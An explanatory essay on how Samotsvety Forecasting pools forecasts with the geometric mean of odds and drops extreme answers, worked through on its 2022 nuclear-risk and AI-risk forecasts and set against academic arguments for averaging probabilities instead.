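# How Samotsvety pools forecasts with the geometric mean of odds

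## The procedure, worked through on seven forecasts

Forecasters rarely give the same probability for an event, so anyone who wants to act on their forecasts usually needs to pool them into a single probability. The most familiar way is to take the plain average. Another is to convert each probability to odds, take the geometric mean of the odds, and convert the result back to a probability. In 2022, Samotsvety Forecasting, a small group of forecasters, dropped the highest and lowest forecasts on each question and pooled the rest this second way to publish probabilities of nuclear war and of catastrophe from AI.

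Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started the group as a team on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting tournament that later became INFER. They then invited people with strong records, mostly from the public platform Good Judgment Open. Others joined through social connections, and Samotsvety acknowledged when it published its AI forecasts that this tilted the membership toward the effective altruism movement. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists first place in both 2020 and 2021, with a 2021 relative score (lower is better) of −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up. But most of the track record comes from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within twelve months, a limit that Samotsvety (2023) noted in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*. A question about nuclear use next month is closer to those questions than one about AI in 2100.

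Samotsvety (2022), a March estimate of the nuclear danger to people in London, cited a September 2021 post by Jaime Sevilla, *When Pooling Forecasts, Use the Geometric Mean of Odds*, for its pooling rule, and the 2023 update cited the post again. Sevilla is co-founder and chief executive of Epoch AI, which studies the trajectory of AI. By March 2022 Sevilla had also proposed a more complex method, but the group wrote that it did not yet fully understand it and saw a greater risk of overfitting.

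### Odds, log odds and the formula

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25 (1 to 4), 50% to odds of 1, and 80% to odds of 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives back the probability.

Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and they have no limit in either direction. The log odds of an event and its opposite have the same size and opposite signs. For example, 20% is −1.39 and 80% is +1.39.

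The arithmetic mean of a set of forecasts is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of forecasters, n. Statisticians call this linear pooling. The median is the middle forecast once they are in order of size. The geometric mean of odds is the nth root of the product of the n odds, and its usual name in the academic literature is logarithmic pooling. With o₁ to oₙ for the odds:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

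Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and the root into a division, so the same rule is an ordinary average on a different scale:

pooled log odds = (ln o₁ + ln o₂ + … + ln oₙ) / n

It is also possible to skip the odds and work from the probabilities. Let G be the geometric mean of the probabilities, (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), and let H be the geometric mean of their complements, ((1−p₁) × … × (1−pₙ))^(1/n). The pooled odds are then G/H, and converting them to a probability gives:

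pooled probability = G / (G + H)

Tammet, Järv and Draheim write the rule this way for two sources in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026). Neyman suggests in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) that the most natural way to see the rule is perhaps as an average of log odds.

Whenever forecasters disagree, G and H add up to less than 1, so they cannot be used directly as the chances of "yes" and "no". Dividing each by G + H makes them add up to 1. It also means that the pooled answer does not depend on whether the question asks if the event will happen or if it will not.

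### Seven forecasts of nuclear use in Ukraine

In October, seven months into Russia's full-scale invasion, Samotsvety (2022) asked its forecasters for the probability that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within the next month. The seven answers were 27%, 4%, 2%, 0.1%, 9%, 8% and 7%. One forecaster mentioned a rule of thumb from Good Judgment Open against going below 5% when the decision rests with a single person, but three of the seven forecasts were below 5%.

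In order of size, the forecasts convert as follows.

| Probability | Odds | Odds as a ratio | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.3699 | 1 to 2.7 | −0.99 |
| 9% | 0.0989 | 1 to 10.1 | −2.31 |
| 8% | 0.0870 | 1 to 11.5 | −2.44 |
| 7% | 0.0753 | 1 to 13.3 | −2.59 |
| 4% | 0.0417 | 1 to 24 | −3.18 |
| 2% | 0.0204 | 1 to 49 | −3.89 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |

The probabilities add up to 57.1%, so their arithmetic mean is 8.2%. The median is 7%. The log odds add up to −22.31, and dividing by seven gives −3.19. Undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean of the odds, about 0.041. That is a probability of 4.0%, about half the arithmetic mean.

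Samotsvety drops the 27% and 0.1% forecasts before pooling. The log odds of the remaining five add up to −14.41 and average −2.88. This gives odds of 0.0560 and a probability of 0.0560/1.0560, or 5.3%, which matches the group's published figure of 0.053025.

| | All seven | Middle five |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| Median | 7% | 7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 5.3% |

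Dropping the two extremes lowers the arithmetic mean and raises the geometric mean of odds. The 27% is the outlier on the probability scale, 18 percentage points above the next-highest forecast. On the log-odds scale it is only 1.3 units above that forecast, while the 0.1% is three units below the next-lowest.

The phrase "geometric mean of the samples" in the post's note on aggregation leaves some doubt about which geometric mean the group took. The plain geometric mean of the five probabilities is 5.26%, close but not equal to the published number. The third form of the formula accounts for the difference, since G is 0.0526, H is 0.9396, and G/(G + H) is 0.0530.

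*Samotsvety Nuclear Risk Update October 2022* (2022) first gave 8.6% for this question, and a reader objected in the comments that the answer should be 5.3%. The reply confirmed that the method was the geometric mean of the odds and admitted that the calculation had missed the last estimate, 7%. That omission alone does not produce 8.6%, because trimming the remaining six forecasts leaves four, which pool to 4.9%. Multiplying those four odds but still taking the fifth root does give 8.6%. This has the same effect as adding a fifth forecast of 50% for nuclear use within the month, since 50% means odds of 1, which leave the product unchanged. The same error reproduces the 23% that the post first gave for nuclear use within a year, which the group corrected to 16%.

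### When the two means agree and when they part

For most everyday questions, the choice of mean hardly matters. Samotsvety's 2023 update listed both means of its forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which it defined by a demanding version of the Turing test. Eight forecasters gave between 20% and 40% for arrival by 2030. The arithmetic mean was 0.31 and the geometric mean of odds was 0.30. For 2050, both means were 0.63. For 2100, the forecasts ranged from 67% to 93%, and the means were 0.81 and 0.82.

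The reason is that the conversion from probability to log odds is curved. If it were a straight line, averaging before or after converting would give the same result. *When Can You Fit a Linear Probability Model?* (von Hippel, 2017), which is about choosing between regression models, describes the conversion as nearly straight from 20% to 80%. It bends sharply toward either end. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log odds, whereas going from 1% to 2% adds 0.70.

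The bend also determines which mean is higher. When all the forecasts are below 50%, the geometric mean of odds is lower than the arithmetic mean, and when all are above 50%, it is higher. With forecasts on both sides, the result depends on which are more extreme. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, Tammet and colleagues get an arithmetic mean of 55% and a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 57%, because 80% is further from 50% than 30% is.

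Sevilla measured the gap by simulating 100,000 sets of ten forecasts whose log odds followed a normal distribution. The two pools typically differed by 0 to 3 percentage points when the individual probabilities mostly fell between 10% and 90%, and by 0 to 18 points when they spread out to between 0.7% and 99.2%.

Percentage points are a poor guide for rare events, however. The two answers in the Ukraine example differ by only about 4 points, but one is twice the other. At probabilities of a few percent or less, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so the ratio between forecasts is what matters. Two forecasts of 1% and 4% have an arithmetic mean of 2.5% and a geometric mean of odds of 2.0%. If the lower forecast falls from 1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean falls only to 2.0%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.2%. The two methods give similar results when low forecasts are close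 together, as with the middle five Ukraine forecasts, which give 6.0% and 5.3%.

Gaps of this kind occur in published work. The October post cites Luisa Rodríguez's analysis of the yearly chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. According to Samotsvety, the arithmetic mean of the estimates in that analysis is 0.38% a year and the geometric mean of odds is 0.13%, about a third of that.

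### A forecast of exactly zero

A single forecast, if low enough, can pull the pooled probability all the way to 0%. If the most skeptical of the seven Ukraine forecasters had answered 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the pool would have fallen from 4.0% to 2.9%. If that forecaster had answered one in a hundred million, as one forecaster did for a nuclear strike on London that October, the pool would have been 0.8%. An answer of exactly 0% would have made the product of the odds zero, and so the pooled probability 0%, whatever the other six forecast. With the same 0% answer, the arithmetic mean would have fallen only from 8.2% to 8.1%.

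*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect." *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) gives it as one reason to prefer a linear pool when combining expert opinions. Neyman avoids the problem by defining the logarithmic pool only for forecasts that give every outcome a probability above zero. A forecast of 100% likewise makes the pooled forecast 100%, unless someone else says 0%, in which case the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

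When Samotsvety asked whether a Russian nuclear weapon used in Ukraine would be a tactical one, one forecaster answered "Yes." Read as 100%, that answer would have made the untrimmed pool 100%. The published 96% matches the pool of the five forecasts left after dropping that answer and the lowest forecast.

The two standard measures of forecast error also differ most for forecasts of 0% or 100%. The Brier score of a yes/no forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better on both. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 8% has a Brier score of 0.85 and a log score of 2.5, and one who gave it 0.1% has 1.00 and 6.9. A forecaster who gave it 0% also has a Brier score of 1.00, but an infinite log score.

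## What dropping the highest and lowest forecast does

In the Ukraine example, dropping the highest and lowest of the seven forecasts raised the geometric mean of odds from 4.0% to 5.3%. The effect was much larger in March 2022, when Samotsvety collected forecasts from eight people, five of them members of the group, on the risk of dying in London from a nuclear explosion within the next month. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts raised the pooled estimate from 3.1 to 24 micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death.

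The group assumed that a reader had about 50 years left to live, so 24 micromorts meant losing about ten hours of expected life. The untrimmed figure means losing less than an hour and a half. The group did not recommend leaving the city, and the lower figure would have supported the same advice.

### Four pooled steps in March 2022

The 24 micromorts are the product of four probabilities, each pooled separately:

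- 0.067% for nuclear warfare between NATO and Russia within the month
- 18% for a nuclear weapon hitting London if that happened
- 25% for a well-informed person failing to get out beforehand
- 78% for dying if the bomb fell

Multiplying them gives 0.0000235, or 23.5 micromorts, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

Samotsvety said it trimmed because of "the extremity of outliers." In the comments, a reader asked why the chance of nuclear war in the next month was as low as 0.034%, about half the figure the group used. Samotsvety replied that one forecaster was "really low" on that step, and that this was one reason it preferred the pool without the extremes. In an untrimmed pool of eight, a single rare-event forecast 10,000 times lower than the others divides the result by 3.2, the eighth root of 10,000. If several steps each contain such a forecast, these reductions multiply.

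The comments also show that trimming can prevent a forecaster's revision from changing the pooled result. Sempere had put the chance of London being hit, given a nuclear exchange, at about 5%, partly because a missile might be intercepted. After a reader pointed out that London had effectively no missile shield, he moved to between 8% and 10%. But 5% had been the lowest answer on that step, so the pool had never included it and the estimate of 24 micromorts did not change. Without trimming, a move from 5% to 9% would have raised the pooled odds on that step by about 8%. With trimming, the reader's correction could affect the published number only if it also persuaded someone nearer the middle.

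### A tenfold gap, mostly closed

In October 2022, Samotsvety asked seven forecasters for the probability that a nuclear weapon would hit London that month. The answers were 1%, 0.056%, 0.1251%, 0.000001%, 0.0144%, 0.12% and 0.1%. The lowest is one in a hundred million, which would mean one strike about every eight million years if the monthly risk stayed constant.

| Forecasts dropped from each end | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
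|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% | 0.020% |
| One (the group's rule) | 0.083% | 0.066% |
| Two | 0.092% | 0.088% |
| Three (the median) | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The arithmetic mean of all seven forecasts is ten times their geometric mean of odds. After the group drops the highest and lowest forecasts, the arithmetic mean is only about a quarter higher. Trimming and then taking the arithmetic mean would give a result closer to the published 0.066% than taking the geometric mean of odds without trimming.

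As in the Ukraine example, the two means move in opposite directions because a different forecast is the outlier on each scale. The 1% forecast makes up 71% of the sum of the probabilities, so removing it sharply lowers the arithmetic mean. On the log-odds scale, the 1% forecast is 2.7 units above the average of the middle five, while the one-in-a-hundred-million forecast is 11.1 units below it, so dropping both raises the geometric mean of odds. Dropping only the lowest forecast would have given a geometric mean of odds of 0.10%, and dropping only the highest would have given 0.010%.

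Trimming raises the geometric mean of odds only when the lowest forecast is further from the rest, in log odds, than the highest is. This is common for rare events, because the log-odds scale has much more room below 0.1% than between 0.1% and any higher probability a sensible forecaster would give.

Trimming also doesn't always bring the two means close together. The group also asked for the chance of a strike on London in October if Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine that month. The seven answers ranged from 0.000001% to 0.125%. Trimming raises the geometric mean of odds from 0.003% to 0.006% and lowers the arithmetic mean from 0.035% to 0.024%, which is still almost four times the trimmed geometric mean. The highest of the middle five answers is 100 times the lowest, compared with nine times for the unconditional question. Dropping one forecast from each end helps when one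 or two people are far from everyone else, but not when the whole group is spread out.

As the October post pointed out, a dropped forecast still affects the pool because it determines which other forecasts stay in. If the most skeptical forecaster had not answered the unconditional question, the rule would have dropped the 0.0144% forecast instead, and the pool would have been 0.096% rather than 0.066%. A trimmed forecast affects the pool only through its rank. The median treats every forecast except the middle one this way, and trimming more forecasts from both ends eventually gives the median, whichever mean is used.

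### The consistency check

The October post also estimated the risk to London in three steps, where the March forecast had used four. Sempere multiplied the pooled probabilities for the three steps and got 0.019%, compared with 0.066% from the direct estimate.

The published lists appear to keep the forecasters in the same order, so readers can see whose forecasts the rule removed. The numbers in brackets are positions in the list.

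| Question | Highest, dropped | Lowest, dropped | All seven | Middle five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month | 27% (1) | 0.1% (4) | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine within a month of that | 30% (6) | 0.001% (4) | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| London is hit within a month of that | 99.85% (3) | 0.2% (6) | 22% | 14% |
| Product of the three steps | | | 0.011% | 0.019% |
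| London is hit in October, asked directly | 1% (1) | 0.000001% (4) | 0.020% | 0.066% |

Sempere thought the product should be the higher of the two. Each step allows a month after the previous one, so the chain can last about three months, while the direct question covered only October. Sempere argued that a threefold difference is fairly normal for events below 1%, and that the product, which is the headline figure of 0.02%, deserved more weight.

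A reader named Dan noted in the comments that the direct question also covers routes to a strike that do not begin in Ukraine. That is true, but it explains little of the gap between 0.019% and 0.066%. The group's pooled chance of a strike on London without Russian nuclear use in Ukraine was 0.006%, and adding that to 0.019% gives only 0.025%.

Trimming made the mismatch worse in this case. The direct answer is 1.8 times the product without trimming and 3.4 times with it. This is a weak argument for the untrimmed pool, because much of its better agreement comes from one extremely low forecast. But it shows that removing outliers from each question does not necessarily make the answers consistent with each other.

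The rule drops the highest and lowest forecast on each question separately, so the middle five do not come from the same five people each time. The sixth forecaster gave the highest answer on whether the conflict would spread and the lowest on whether London would then be hit, so the rule removed both. These answers may have been parts of one view, that a nuclear conflict would probably spread but stay away from large cities. Multiplying each forecaster's three answers first, then trimming and pooling the results, gives 0.012% instead of 0.019%.

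Samotsvety also made a calculation error at first, which produced 8.6% for nuclear use in Ukraine. Before the group corrected it, the chain gave 0.055% for London, almost three times the corrected figure. While fixing the error, the group noticed how sensitive the results were to individual forecasts and planned to recruit more forecasters.

### AI forecasts from September 2022

The clearest statement of the rule appears with the AI forecasts Lifland compiled in September 2022. Eleven forecasters answered five questions. Samotsvety published the pooled results and ranges but not the individual forecasts.

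If the published ranges cover all eleven forecasts, we can still work out what trimming did. For misaligned AI takeover by 2100, the trimmed pool was 25%, or −1.10 in log odds, so the nine forecasts in it add up to −9.89. Adding back the ends of the range, 3% (−3.48) and 91.5% (+2.38), gives −10.99. Dividing by eleven gives −1.00, so the pool would have been 27% without trimming. The same calculation works for the other questions, to within about a percentage point.

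| Question | Range | Published pool | Pool without trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 3–91.5% | 25% | 27% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 4–98% | 38% | 42% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 45–99.5% | 81% | 84% |
| AGI within 20 years | 10–70% | 32% | 32% |
| AGI by 2100 | 45–80% | 73% | 72% |

The takeover and transformative AI questions assumed that no other catastrophe came first. The second question covered any existential catastrophe caused by AI, not only a takeover, and assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070.

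Trimming changes the pool here by at most four percentage points, although the forecasters disagreed widely. Their forecasts ranged from 3% to 91.5%, which covers most of the probability scale but spans only 5.9 units in log odds, compared with 13.8 for the London question. The highest and lowest forecasts also pull the pool in opposite directions, so their effects largely cancel out. On both questions about catastrophe, trimming lowered the pool because the highest forecast was farther from the pool in log odds than the lowest.

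Lifland also published a separate pool for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining, to address the worry that the group shared a bias. Their pooled probability was 14% for takeover, compared with 25% in the main pool, and 23% for existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070, compared with 38%. These differences are large and in the direction a critic of the group would expect. But dropping the highest and lowest forecasts leaves only three of the five, compared with nine of the eleven in the main pool, so each remaining forecast has more effect on the result. If one of the three had forecast 20% instead of 10% on takeover, the pool would have risen from 14% to about 18%. The same change by one of the nine would have raised the main pool from 25% to about 27%.

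### No stated rule in January 2023

The group's next AI forecast, the January 2023 update on AGI timelines, does not state a pooling rule. Samotsvety published the arithmetic mean, the plain geometric mean and the geometric mean of odds, and did not mention dropping any forecasts. The individual forecasts suggest that it kept all eight. For AGI by 2050, the geometric mean of odds is 0.630 with all eight and 0.638 without the highest and lowest, and the published figure is 0.63. The figures for 2030 and 2100 round to the same values either way.

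The update describes the September forecasts as "a bit lower" than its own, which compares a trimmed pool with what looks like an untrimmed one. This probably matters little, since trimming had moved the September figures for AGI by only about a point. The change in the definition of AGI between the two surveys is a bigger obstacle to comparing them.

One average in the update leaves out two forecasts, though not under any rule. Six of the eight forecasters named the year by which AGI would be 90% likely, and the published average of their answers is 2164. The other two gave no year because they thought other catastrophes might prevent AGI from ever arriving, and put its eventual probability at only 80% to 90%. Leaving them out in effect trims the two latest answers and none of the earliest. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median of all eight is 2225.

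David Atkinson, who was adding the forecasts to Epoch AI's literature review, described another approach in a comment on the update. He fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve over possible arrival dates, to each person's answers and then pooled the curves by the geometric mean of odds. The results for 2030 and 2050 were close, but the 90% date moved from 2164 to 2104. A gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that AGI may never arrive. How those two forecasters were treated changed the answer far more than any choice among the three means would have.

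### Is trimming justified?

The October post gave two estimates of the hours of life a person would lose by staying in London, one from the full range of forecasts and one from the trimmed pool. Sempere preferred the trimmed version but wrote that "it's hard to say why," and suggested that dropping the minimum and maximum might be a good way to filter out the least accurate forecasts. The post offers no data on whether it is.

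Dan's comment comes closest to a test. Dan compared each forecaster's direct answer on London with the product of their three steps. The two were within a factor of two of each other for three of the seven forecasters, but for the other four the direct answer was 8 to 48 times the product. Those four also failed at least one of Dan's other checks, which looked for answers with odds more than a hundred times more extreme than the next forecaster's and for implausible ratios between one-month and one-year forecasts.

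Sempere replied that the inconsistencies came partly from working fast, like an emergency response team, and that trimming had already kept the suspect forecasts out of the pool. Trimming did remove the two outliers Dan singled out, the 0.001% for the conflict spreading within a month and the 99.85% for London being hit. But it kept one forecaster's 1% for the conflict spreading within a month and 15% within a year, one of the ratios Dan found implausible.

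The rule also dropped both answers from one of the three forecasters who had passed every consistency check. This person gave the highest forecasts, 27% for nuclear use in Ukraine and 1% for a strike on London. Pooling only those three forecasters, without trimming, gives 0.18% for London from their direct estimates and 0.25% from their estimates of the steps. The published 0.02% is lower than any of their individual estimates. Choosing forecasters for consistency rather than for being near the middle gives an answer about ten times higher. Three people are too few to show which approach is more accurate, and consistent forecasters can still be wrong.

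When a set of forecasts includes poorly calibrated outliers, Sevilla recommends excluding them if possible and taking the geometric mean of odds of the rest, or otherwise using a method that resists outliers, such as the median. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Identifying poorly calibrated forecasters requires a record of their past forecasts, or at least a check like Dan's. Samotsvety's rule drops the highest and lowest forecasts on the current question regardless of calibration, so it removes two people even if nobody is poorly calibrated, and still only two if four people are. Sevilla acknowledged not having a clear way to detect outliers.

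An extreme forecaster may also know something the others do not. One member of Samotsvety recalled giving a tied national election a 10% to 20% chance when the crowd was near zero, but also having been badly wrong about a summit between Biden and Putin. Lifland ranked AI forecasts by individuals with good judgment who had spent a great deal of time on the subject above the group's pooled forecasts. If such a person joined the group and disagreed strongly with the rest, the rule would discard the forecast Lifland considered most valuable.

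Dan suggested asking the outlying forecasters whether they stood by their numbers and why. This would separate a slip or a careless string of zeros from a considered view, which no formula can do from the numbers alone. When there is no time to ask, trimming is a reasonable precaution for very rare events, where one careless answer can shrink the geometric mean of odds several times over. Trimming is harder to defend for the AI questions, where the highest and lowest forecasts nearly cancelled out and the group was running a survey rather than responding to an emergency.

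## The arguments for averaging odds and for averaging probabilities

Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds for its good performance on resolved questions and for two theoretical properties. It gives the same answer whether a group pools its forecasts before or after updating on new evidence, and it responds to differences between very low forecasts, even when those differences barely change the arithmetic mean. Critics answered that neither property is always desirable, and that averaging odds can lead to bad bets and to probabilities that do not sum correctly.

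### Pooling before or after new evidence

Suppose one forecaster gives an event 10% and another gives it 50%. Both then learn something that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, each should multiply their odds by three. This moves the first from 10% to 25% and the second from 50% to 75%.

| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
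|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 25%, then 50% | 25% and 75%, then 50% |
| Arithmetic mean | 30%, then 56% | 25% and 75%, then 50% |

The geometric mean of odds is the same whether forecasters update on shared evidence before or after pooling their forecasts. For example, if the evidence triples everyone's odds, it adds the same amount to each person's log odds and therefore to their average. This property is called external Bayesianity, meaning that from the outside, the group behaves like one person who follows Bayes' rule.

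*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that under certain regularity conditions the geometric pool is the only formula with this property. The forecasters' weights may differ, but none can be negative and they must add up to 1. The forecasters must also share a likelihood, meaning they agree on how probable the new data would be under each possible answer. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) described all the externally Bayesian formulas and the conditions under which the result is a geometric average.

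The theorem applies only if the forecasters share a likelihood, and that condition is hard to meet. People who disagree about whether Russia will use a nuclear weapon may well also disagree about how much a new threat from Moscow should change the probability.

Alex Mennen, who argued the opposite case in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, considers external Bayesianity a defect in any rule that always gives forecasters equal weight. If one forecaster thought the new evidence more likely than the other did, its arrival should change how much we trust each of them. In the example, suppose the evidence had a 60% chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The forecaster at 10% should then have given the evidence a 24% chance of appearing, and the forecaster at 50% should have given it a 40% chance. Adjusting their weights in that proportion, from 50:50 to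 37.5:62.5, gives an arithmetic mean of 56% for the updated forecasts, the same result as pooling first and then updating.

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, credit the general version of this result to Raiffa in 1968. They imagine two equally expert racegoers who disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. When a newspaper reports that it did, the racegoer who expected the win deserves more weight in forecasting today's race. They conclude that the arithmetic mean's failure to be externally Bayesian may not be a decisive objection to it.

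Sevilla replied that pooling adds no new information about the forecasters. Mennen answered that the information comes from the evidence, not the pooling, which seems right. But a single piece of evidence may reveal little about which forecasters are more reliable, and few groups keep the records they would need to adjust the weights properly. Sevilla also gave this argument less weight than the accuracy data, because the arithmetic mean has attractive properties too.

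### How much an extreme forecast should count

Sevilla's other argument uses an example in which an outsider gives an event a 10% probability and an insider with privileged information gives it 0.1%. The geometric mean of odds gives a pooled probability of 1.04%, which falls to 0.33% if the insider says 0.01% instead. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is about 5% in both cases, so the tenfold change in the insider's forecast barely affects it.

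Mennen objected that this example assumes the person with the extreme forecast knows more. If we know that, we should give the insider more weight whichever mean we use. Sevilla thought the argument worked just as well for two equally knowledgeable forecasters.

The best defense of that reply assumes that the experts are calibrated. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden consider one expert who gives an outcome a 0.1% probability and another who gives it 50%. If both are calibrated, the first must have strong evidence against the outcome, while the second has no evidence either way. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3%, which they find more sensible than the arithmetic mean of 25%.

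In a simulation, a commenter on Mennen's post found a similar advantage for averaging log odds over averaging probabilities, across a wide range of settings. The probability of an event started at 50% and moved as information arrived, and each expert saw the current probability at a random moment. More extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had looked later and knew more. Mennen accepted that there were compelling reasons for this advantage in the model.

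But the simulation starts at 50%, and many of Samotsvety's questions concerned events that almost everyone considered unlikely from the start. Mennen gives an example in which the less extreme forecast is the informed one. Two experts forecast the exact sequence of 20 coin flips. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence, and so claims to know something unusual about the coin. Similarly, a very low forecast for a nuclear strike may reflect only how rare nuclear strikes are, while a high one may reflect specific information. Averaging log odds gives the low forecast more influence in both cases.

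The arithmetic mean is also the right answer in some simple cases. Suppose two forecasters have each studied 100 different cases, and the event happened in 10 of the first forecaster's cases and 1 of the second's. Together they have seen it 11 times in 200, or 5.5%, which is the arithmetic mean of 10% and 1%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. Pettigrew and Weisberg make this point about large samples of equal size in *Geometric Pooling*, although their paper mostly looks for good arguments for the geometric method. They find a better argument for it when people pool their opinions about the underlying rate rather than about the next event. If one person sees 70 heads in 100 coin flips and another sees 30 in a different 100, geometrically pooling their probabilities for each possible bias of the coin is equivalent to having seen 50 heads in 100. The proportion of heads is right, but the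 result reflects only half as many flips as they saw.

### Two means and two scores

Eric Neyman, commenting on Sevilla's post, connected each mean to a measure of forecast error. Suppose you have forecasts of 10% and 50% and don't know which to trust. Whether or not the event happens, a pooled forecast can guarantee a better score than you would get on average by picking one of the two at random.

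| | Error if the event happens | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, random forecaster | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Brier score, arithmetic mean (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Log score, random forecaster | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Log score, geometric mean of odds (25%) | 1.39 | 0.29 |

The arithmetic mean improves the Brier score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees as much. For example, a forecast of 35% would improve the score by more if the event happened, but by less than 0.01 if it didn't. For the log score, the geometric mean of odds gives the largest guaranteed improvement, 0.11.

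Neyman advised choosing a mean by asking whether the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters, not by how the forecast will be scored. If the difference matters, the log score and the geometric mean of odds are the natural choices. If both numbers might as well be zero, the Brier score and the arithmetic mean of probabilities will do. The difference clearly matters to someone deciding whether to leave London.

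Still, beating a randomly chosen forecaster is a weak standard, and the guarantee doesn't establish which mean will be more accurate. The geometric method also gets a very bad log score when one forecaster gives almost no chance to something that then happens. Neyman and Roughgarden show that a single such forecast can lower the pool's total score by more than it can ever regain, so they assume calibrated experts when they design a method for learning each expert's weight.

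### Ord's bet

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to Sevilla's recommendation with an example of a choice between two options. One is worth 10 for certain. The other is worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and two experts put its chance of success at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble has an expected value of about 25 with the arithmetic mean, so you should take it, but only about 5 with the geometric mean of odds, so you should take the certain 10.

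If the second expert instead gives a probability of one in a billion, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls so far that the gamble would be worth less than 10 even with a prize of 500,000. Ord thought this was crazy because, when one of two experts sees a 10% chance of winning 500,000, the gamble is worth taking however low the other expert's estimate is.

Ord treated each expert as equally likely to be right, and on that assumption the arithmetic mean follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Sevilla accepted this for rival models, of which only one can be right. For example, one forecast of when transformative AI will arrive might assume that it comes from today's methods, and another that it comes from emulated minds. The correct way to combine them is to multiply each forecast by the probability of its assumption and add the results. For all-considered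 judgments, in which forecasters have already taken the competing possibilities into account, Sevilla still preferred the geometric mean of odds, though less confidently than before.

Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, think the arithmetic mean may be justified on procedural grounds, but not as a way of making the best use of people's knowledge. Ord's case seems to be an exception, since the average is exactly what a well-informed person would believe if one expert were right and there were no way to tell which.

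It can be hard to know which kind of disagreement a group has. Samotsvety's members disagreed widely about AI takeover, but we can't tell from the published numbers whether they weighed the same considerations differently or had incompatible pictures of how AI would develop.

Sempere questioned the extreme numbers in Ord's examples. He said that if two reasonably calibrated forecasters gave 50% and something like one in ten trillion, either one had decisive information or something had gone badly wrong. If the second was willing to bet at those odds, Sempere would take the number very seriously. Ord replied that scientists often report such figures because they calculate a tiny probability from a model and forget to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Samotsvety's October 2022 survey, which included a forecast of one in a hundred million for London, suggests that choosing experienced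 forecasters doesn't remove the problem.

Ord also gives examples that count against both means. Suppose two experts put the yearly chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%. These estimates imply expected lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505 years. A constant yearly risk would have to be about 0.2% to give that average lifespan, well below both the arithmetic mean of the probabilities (5.05%) and the probability given by the geometric mean of odds (1.04%). No single yearly probability can represent both views, because each year the institution survives is evidence for the lower estimate.

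In another of Ord's examples, A, B and C each receive one of three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. The highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards, and each privately tells you that C has a 50% chance of winning. Neither of them can have the king, so C must have it and the correct probability is 100%. Any average of the two forecasts gives 50%. Sevilla later described this as a failure of a condition that Neyman had proposed, under which each additional forecast adds less information than the one before. Here the second forecast adds more information than the first, because you need both to know that C has the king.

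### Probabilities that don't add up

Mennen's main objection is that averaging log odds can break the rule that the probabilities of exclusive events add up. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C must happen, and three experts each favor a different one, giving it 50% and the other two 25% each. Each event then gets odds of 1, 1/3 and 1/3, and their geometric mean corresponds to a probability of 32.5%. The three pooled probabilities add up to 97.4%. The arithmetic mean gives each event a probability of one third, so the total is 100%.

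One remedy is to renormalize the three results by scaling them up until they add to 100%. Mennen replied that A's probability then depends on which questions we ask. It is 32.5% if we ask only about A, but 33.3% if we also ask about B and C. Dividing A's alternatives more finely before pooling can raise its probability but never lower it. We could therefore predict the direction of any change before hearing the extra answers, which we shouldn't be able to do if the original probability was sound.

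In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Geometric pooling over rain and no rain leaves the chance of no rain at 50%, but pooling over heavy rain, light rain and no rain raises it to about 51.5%.

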